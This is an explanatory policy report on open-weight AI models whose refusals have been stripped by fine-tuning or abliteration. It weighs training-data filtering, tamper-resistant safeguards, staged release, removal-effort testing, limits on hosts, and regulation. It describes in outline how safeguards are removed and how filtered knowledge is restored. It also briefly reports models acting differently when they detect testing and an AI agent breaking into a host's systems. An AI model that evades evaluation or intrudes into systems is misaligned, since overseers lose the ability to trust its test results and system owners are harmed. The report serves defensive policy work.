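Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored what the model was doing and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests. Those scores are useful measures of what the model can do, but they don't show how long its refusals would last.

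### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering has the best experimental support of the requests, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the biology most relevant to weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, slightly fewer than Llama 3.1 8B.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share discarded from that stage. The second program used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

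O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, when guessing among four options should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their performance on subjects outside biology didn't suffer.

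The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material missing from their training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. Defences that developers add after a model has learned the material had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked this knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia-style text, a rough imitation of how a business adapts a model.

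The whole attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good text. The collection of texts and test questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000, even though it was a harmless substitute for dangerous material.

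Restoring missing knowledge to a model is harder than removing its refusals. Removing refusals exposes information already in the model, but missing knowledge consists of many separate facts. An attacker has to find texts that contain them, work out which texts are right and then train the model on them. Someone who can do all that is much more skilled than the novices people worry about most, and has less need of a model's help.

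Users can get around the filtering by giving the model a document along with the question. The filtered models answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in this case, because anyone who can find the passage can also read it. That seems to understate the risk, since a novice may find a scientific paper and understand almost none of it, and explaining difficult papers is one of the things these models do best. Still, an attacker has to know which paper to look for, and an honest biologist can use the same method to recover much of the knowledge the filter removed.

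The models in the experiment were also small, briefly trained and never taught to hold a conversation. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the related science it was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues list that question as future work, and it is important because people worry most about large models.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and used only about half as much of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. But halving the data would plausibly do little, because important facts appear in many documents and a model trained on half of them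 will still encounter most of the facts. A filter probably has to remove nearly every document on a subject to keep a model from learning it.

Teaching a model falsehoods doesn't seem to be a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the dangerous texts with deliberate errors, then added the rewritten texts to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology helped them guess what a right answer looks like.

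### Why filtering won't stop persuasion

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to filter out known terrorist content as well as hazardous knowledge. The two are very different jobs.

The details of a biological weapon come from a small number of specialised documents, and a model trained without them is unlikely to get those details right. But a model learns to write persuasively from advertisements, sermons, election speeches, novels and advice columns. It learns fundraising from charities, and can learn which places are crowded from travel guides and local news. A developer who removed all of that would have very little left to train on. Removing manifestos and propaganda magazines might make a model worse at imitating a particular group or praising a particular killer, but the stripped Llama's 20 points about a sham charity probably came more from ordinary guides on running a charity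 than from anything a terrorist wrote.

Research on offensive text supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two teams that filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data, and both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that filtering can remove precise knowledge but can't reliably remove a tendency, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, because a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. A model may even need to have seen some propaganda in training to recognise it and refuse to write more.

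Hacking falls somewhere in between. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. If a lack of general competence is what limits a model's hacking, a model that gets better at programming will also get better at hacking, and a developer can't filter programming out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

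Filtering would therefore help most against the rarest and deadliest plots and least against the recruitment of teenagers, the danger Hadley emphasises most. Protection against mass-casualty weapons is reason enough to filter, but a model trained on carefully filtered data could still do very badly on the October benchmark once somebody removes its safeguards.

### Refusals that resist removal

Where filtering can't help, researchers hope to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would destroy the abilities that made it worth stealing. They have proposed quite a few ways to do this, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed them in 2025 and found that outsiders could consistently undo the existing techniques with modest effort. Some techniques also had serious side effects, including less fluent writing and weaker performance on unrelated tasks. In July 2026, Hadley still knew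 of no open-weight developer that had convincingly demonstrated a solution.

Combining defences helps. One technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Filtering is weak when someone gives the model a dangerous passage, and adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages. However, no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

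Safeguards are hard to make durable partly because the developer's defence is fixed at release, while attackers can keep trying for years, using methods nobody had thought of when the developer ran its tests. A good test result can show only that a model resisted the attacks people had tried by then.

Partial resistance also gives limited protection, because a single stripped copy can supply everyone. Resistance would slow the spread of stripped copies only if removing the safeguards took more time or money than the most determined volunteer would spend, or damaged the model too much for it to be worth using. Making removal damage the model seems the more realistic goal, since volunteers have shown plenty of determination.

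### Letting testers in first

Accredited testers would need the model's weights, because nobody can measure how hard safeguards are to remove by chatting with a model through a website. UK AISI makes the related point that some safety research is possible only with the weights.

If even one tester leaked the model, the staged release would become an ordinary one. Developers could reduce this risk by having testers work on the developer's machines, though this would make the testers somewhat less independent.

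The closest thing to a trial of this idea is Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which the company announced on 14 August 2026, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

The two weeks between the announcement of GLM-5.3 and the release of its weights were probably too short for thorough outside testing. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement and nearly three weeks after the weights came out. It completed its assessment of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release on 16 June. CAISI may have started only when it could download the weights, in which case earlier access would have solved most of the problem. Going by these dates, if Z.ai had waited five or six weeks after the announcement to release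 the weights, CAISI could have reported while Z.ai could still act on its findings.

Anthropic's test showed that the delay didn't make the refusals durable either. Time for testing helps only if someone tests the right thing and the developer is prepared to act on the results.

Staged release also has an advantage against hacking that it won't have against terrorism in general, because defenders can use early access to find and fix weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model. Most subjects in the October benchmark involve nothing comparable for defenders to fix, so early release to selected users would be useful there only for testing.

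Terrorism may not get much of that testing. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) complained in July that government reviews of new models concentrate on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it offered to help developers test for terrorist misuse before release. A more general problem, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, is that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Training the model intensively to use that ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should make it harder to miss.

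### What should count as failing

According to The National, a developer that withholds a model that fails the test should also tell governments the result. The request to withhold could be moderate or very severe, depending entirely on the test.

If a rule required developers to remove each model's safeguards and then run the October benchmark, nearly every new open-weight model would probably fail, since all 13 versions tested without safeguards did. Even small models that contain almost no dangerous knowledge would probably fail. A rule that tested only how hard the safeguards are to remove would have much the same effect, because no current model is known to resist removal well. Either rule would come close to the ban on open weights that the group says it doesn't want.

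Hadley's July version, which would restrict only highly capable models whose safeguards prove removable, was more sensible. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 8B could be released even though its refusals are easy to remove, because it has little expert knowledge. Releasing a model like GLM-5.3 would be much harder to justify.

OpenAI applied something similar to gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the deliberately misused versions and concluded that they had not reached OpenAI's internal threshold of "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that threshold when it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results contributed to the decision to release the models. This is a good precedent for judging a model by what it can do without refusals,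 though OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss was much more dangerous than the open models people already had, and found that it wasn't. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but if every developer may go slightly beyond the last one, the small steps can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have approved all at once. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the absolute level of danger as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of o3, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for them.

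### What a useful result would look like

A developer should report how much effort each attempt to remove a model's safeguards took, how many refusals remained and how much ability the modified copy kept. Buyers and governments would learn very little from a single verdict of "resistant" or "not resistant", because somebody with enough time and money can remove almost any refusal. The numbers below are invented.

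| Effort allowed | Harmful requests refused | General ability kept | Expert biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 97% | 100% | Hidden by refusals |
| One day on a home computer | 85% | 98% | 12% |
| One week on rented servers | 30% | 90% | 31% |
| A skilled team for a month | 2% | 88% | 38% |

This imaginary model would resist a hobbyist much better than today's models do. The developer should still base the release decision on the last row, because the skilled team might post its copy online. If general ability in that row had fallen to 30%, the team's copy would be nearly useless and the developer would have a strong case for releasing the model.

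Existing studies neglect the effort needed to remove safeguards more than any other figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The same measure of effort would work for removing safeguards, provided testers tried several methods and reported the cheapest one that succeeded.

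Refusals need to be counted on a common set of requests, or developers will choose requests that make their results look good. GLM-5.3 refused either 6% of requests or none after the same kind of edit, apparently depending on which requests were used. Tests of ability have to cover dangerous subjects as well as everyday tasks, and experts should check the answers, because an edited copy that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is much less of a threat than its refusal rate suggests.

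Developers who object that publishing such results would teach people how to strip the model could do as OpenAI did, describing their methods only in outline and keeping the altered copies to themselves. A table of costs and scores would reveal even less. Expense is a weaker objection, because testing would add little to the cost of training a large model. Hadley told CBS News that his group can run its benchmark for $500, though stripping a large model and checking its answers would cost much more.

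## Whether limits on distribution would work

Testing before release can only help with models that developers haven't published yet. Thousands of copies of models with their safeguards removed are already online, and the companies that store, list or run them could make them harder to get.

### What Tech Against Terrorism asks of hosts

The request, quoted in The National, is addressed to companies that "host, serve, list or sell" models. They are asked to keep copies with their safeguards removed, and other modified copies that fail an independent test, out of search results, recommendations and app stores. They are also asked to verify the identity of anyone who wants access to such a copy.

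CBS News describes a ban from public repositories, which is probably a condensed version of the same proposal. If nobody were allowed to host a file, there would be no reason to check the identity of people asking for it. Hadley also told LBC that he wants stripped copies to be "harder to reach" rather than unavailable.

The effect on some sites could still be close to a ban. A large host can pay for identity checks, but a small one would probably find it cheaper to delete the files.

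The identity check would reduce access more than the other measures. A model that a host leaves out of its search results still has a page, and anyone with the link can open it. Removal from app stores would matter mainly for models small enough to run on a phone. A store can reject an app that includes a model whose safeguards have been removed, but some apps run any model file the user loads, and the store doesn't see which file that is.

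### Who could act between release and use

Hadley argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that responsibility for a model should extend along its whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that store and run it.

| Who | What they control | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to publish, and what the model learns | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Host | Search results, downloads and uploaders' accounts | Copies on other sites or passed from person to person |
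| Company running models for customers | Which models it runs, and for whom | Customers who move to a less careful company |
| Company renting out servers | Its customers' accounts | Usually, what customers run on the servers |
| User | Everything on their own machine | – |

Hadley singles out the companies that run models for customers, because they could check on anyone using a stripped model at scale. These companies are best placed to limit the use of the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what a good laptop has, so nearly anyone who wanted to use a stripped version would have to run it on somebody else's computers.

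A company that runs models for its customers could test each model a customer brings with a short set of harmful requests, and question the customer if the model refuses none of them. A company that only rents out servers usually doesn't look at what runs on them, and customers would object if it started. Neither kind of check would apply to the hosted service that Hadley fears if that service ran from a country with lax rules.

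The seller of the extremist chatbot had to advertise it and take payment, and would also have needed a server if customers used it online. Any company providing these services could have cut the seller off without changing the underlying model. But someone who runs a model with its safeguards removed at home needs none of these companies once they have downloaded it.

### Who would find it harder

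Limits would mostly affect people who are curious or impatient. At present, someone can type "uncensored" into a host's search box and choose from the results. With limits, they would have to learn a model's name elsewhere and then prove who they are. Many would probably give up, particularly teenagers and people who don't want their identity recorded.

Limits on distribution would do little to stop people who can remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they could still download the original. A single person who passed the identity check could also undermine the limits by posting the file elsewhere.

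That kind of reposting has already happened with image models. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. This was easier because Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short time before removal, and because another large host would take the files. Reposting would be harder if the main hosts acted together and without notice. It would also be harder for big models. A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about four gigabytes, roughly as much as a film, and is just as easy to pass around, but few volunteers will pay to store and distribute a model of 1.4 terabytes.

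Even imperfect limits could substantially reduce downloads, because 20 accounts accounted for most of the downloads that Sokhansanj counted. A host could start with accounts like those. Their owners could return under new names, but they would lose their followers and their place in the search results.

Fewer downloads wouldn't necessarily mean fewer attacks, though, because the people best able to use technical advice about weapons tend to be the ones who could get around the limits. The people the limits would stop are less likely to carry out a technical attack, but some may be the isolated and suggestible users Hadley worries about most. So limits on distribution would do little about a skilled group planning a biological attack. They would help most with recruitment and encouragement, where filtering the training data helps least.

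The limits would also create risks for people with good reasons to use models without safeguards. An identity check creates a record of who downloaded what, which somebody could steal. Theft is a realistic worry for Hugging Face because an AI agent broke into its systems in July. A security researcher in an authoritarian country might reasonably prefer not to be on such a list at all.

Testing would be affordable if hosts were selective. Hadley's figure of $500 for running the benchmark could be the price per model or for the whole exercise. If it is per model, testing all 29,000 repositories that advertise uncensored models would cost $14.5 million. If it covered all 162 models in the October edition, the cost would be about $3 per model, or $90,000 for all 29,000 repositories. Hosts could lower either total by skipping repackaged copies and testing only models that had reached, say, a thousand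 downloads.

The host should compare each copy with its original, instead of using a fixed pass mark, to keep ordinary compressed copies in the search results and exclude the Llama with its safeguards removed.

### Hugging Face's policy and its removals

Hugging Face already has a rule that could apply to models with their safeguards removed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an archived copy of the company's terms, requires users, before they upload anything, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend the account.

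Taken literally, that requirement is hard to reconcile with uploading a stripped language model, since the uploader or somebody before them has removed the safeguards that minimised the risk. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of these models, so it evidently doesn't treat the rule as a ban on them. It may regard a warning on the model's page, or a condition that users must accept, as an appropriate step. This would fit Jernite's view that "abliterated" doesn't mean "harmful".

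Another part of the policy, also archived by ConductAtlas, covers content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Clear violations are subject to immediate action. In early October 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A second stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, whose name didn't mention attacks, was still available in November to anyone who accepted its conditions. Other uploaders' models advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up, so Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply a consistent rule about stated purpose. It didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the others. It most likely acts on individual complaints and doesn't search for such models systematically, but this is a guess.

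GitHub, the code-sharing site, also judges projects by their purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for making violent extremist propaganda with AI or that encourage it, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed. This rule catches people who advertise such a purpose and spares honest researchers, but an uploader can often comply by rewriting the description and leaving the file unchanged. Tech Against Terrorism's proposal depends on how the model behaves in a test, which is much harder to disguise.

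Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for Hugging Face to make models with their safeguards removed available to everyone. To restrict access, the company would mainly need to add identity verification. It already lets uploaders put conditions on access, and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting models and a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which keeps people from coming across violent or sexual content by accident.

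Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from late October, says that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Some coverage, including Stokel-Walker's, wrongly treats it as already complete. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

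Nvidia says it can help improve safety and model evaluation on the Hugging Face platform, and it has the money and processors to test uploads. It has also promised to keep the platform open, and it sells the chips that people use to run open models. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia warned investors government restrictions could harm the platform. None of this commits Nvidia to stricter or looser rules on models with their safeguards removed.

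### Australia's rules for hosts

The wording about pro-terror material in Hugging Face's terms dates from a change the company made after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns about compliance. eSafety announced the change in November 2025. Hugging Face must now enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

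The legal basis is eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which applies to a service wherever its owner is based, but only as far as people in Australia use it. eSafety has a category for "model distribution platforms", and its *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) lists the duties they may have: policies that make users minimise the risk of a model producing pro-terror material, a way for people to report problems, and systems that deter users from storing or sharing the material itself.

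The last of these duties probably doesn't cover a stripped model, because a file of weights isn't propaganda, even if it can be used to write some. Any duty concerning stripped models therefore depends mainly on the policies and on what counts as an appropriate step. The cases eSafety described in November 2025 concerned sexual images, including images of children, so the part about terrorism seems largely untried.

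Still, this is the clearest example of a law that applies to a model host, and it had effects outside Australia because Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders. By contrast, when eSafety warned a company whose services made fake nude images, the company withdrew those services from Australian users only. A host that found stricter duties too expensive could do the same.

### The EU AI Act

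The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. A provider must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with openly available weights and a genuinely free licence are exempt from the first two duties. None of the four duties requires a provider to ensure that a model's refusals remain in place after people download it.

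The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The EU has had a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties since July 2025. Signatories commit to safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them through further training. This is about as close as European rules come to requiring safeguards that resist removal. Meta declined to sign the code.

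The code also does not treat terrorism as a separate category. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Some terrorist plots would fall under these, but a vehicle attack or a sham charity might not. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, similarly says that AI companies give too little attention to terrorist use.

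Llama 3.1 8B falls well below the threshold for the stricter rules. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, and a common rule of thumb estimates six calculations per weight for each token. That gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Meta has the ordinary duties for this model and has until August 2027 to meet them, because it released the model before August 2025.

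Under EU rules, someone who removes a model's safeguards will almost never become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission said in July 2025 guidelines that a person who modifies a model becomes the new version's provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator it proposed is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

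A third of the computing power used to train Llama 3.1 8B is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. A home graphics card that does 100 trillion calculations a second would need about 76 years to reach that threshold. Removing a small model's safeguards takes minutes, and ten minutes on the same card is 6 × 10¹⁶ calculations, or one four-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration may not count towards the threshold at all, because the guidelines refer to computing power used for training and abliteration doesn't retrain the model.

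The Commission could decide that computing power is the wrong measure here. It called the one-third figure indicative, and removing the refusals from a very capable model arguably changes systemic risk significantly. That argument wouldn't work for a small model like Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't in the systemic-risk category. Even if the Commission treated whoever modified the model as a provider, their duties would cover only the modification. They might have to document what they did and which data they used, which would be an odd requirement for an anonymous uploader and would hardly protect anybody.

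Another obstacle is that the Act's duties apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so they may not cover a hobbyist who gives away a copy without safeguards. It would be easier to apply them to a seller like the one behind the extremist chatbot.

The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer whose powerful open model had poor safety measures, but it mostly cannot fine the people who remove safeguards. Other European laws require hosts to act on reports of illegal content and, under a 2021 regulation, to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. These laws would cover a bomb-making manual posted on a model's page, but they probably do not cover weights, which contain no readable instructions.

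### The United States and Britain

No US federal law specifically prohibits stripping a model's safeguards, or hosting or downloading the result. *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directed agencies to set up a review of new models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not bind anyone who later modifies a model.

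In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights. It abandoned the rule four months later. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat each year but wouldn't restrict any model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, whether or not they release their models' weights. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 140 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B took. Someone who removes the safeguards from a larger model doesn't count as a developer under it, because they haven't used that much computing power themselves.

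US criminal law can apply to a person who supplies a model stripped of its safeguards knowing that the recipient means to use it for terrorism. Proving that knowledge would be very difficult if the person posted the file publicly. Hosts also have broad protection from lawsuits over what their users upload, although courts haven't settled how far it extends to AI models.

Britain has no general AI law. Its Online Safety Act (2023) requires services where users share content to deal with illegal terrorist material, which raises the same doubt about weights as the European rules. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Saved answers from a stripped model could well qualify. Prosecutors would find it harder to argue that the model itself is such a record, since the unmodified version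 contains much the same information and is on many computers.

Parliament could write a narrower law. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. A similar offence for terrorism could cover the extremist chatbot. The offence would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model with its safeguards removed, because its maker adapted it to answer any request, not to help terrorists in particular.

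Press coverage of the October report included replies from Meta and Hugging Face, but none from a government or regulator. In July, Tech Against Terrorism had asked governments to treat the circulation of models with their safeguards removed as a major national-security concern, track where the copies go and plan for their use, which governments could start doing without new laws.
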